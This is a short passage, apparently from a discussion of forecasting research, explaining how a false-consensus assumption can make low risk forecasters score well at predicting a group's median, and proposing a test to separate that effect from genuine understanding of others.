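But the pattern could also appear if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 3%. A participant who puts the risk at 1% and guesses that others agree is off by two percentage points, while one who puts it at 20% and also guesses that others agree is off by 17. The second gets a much worse score even if 20% is the true risk, because most of the group gave low numbers.

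Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to predict the forecasts of a group known to be more worried than they are. The low forecasters should still do well if they did best because they understand other people, but their advantage should shrink or disappear if they did best because they were already close to the median.
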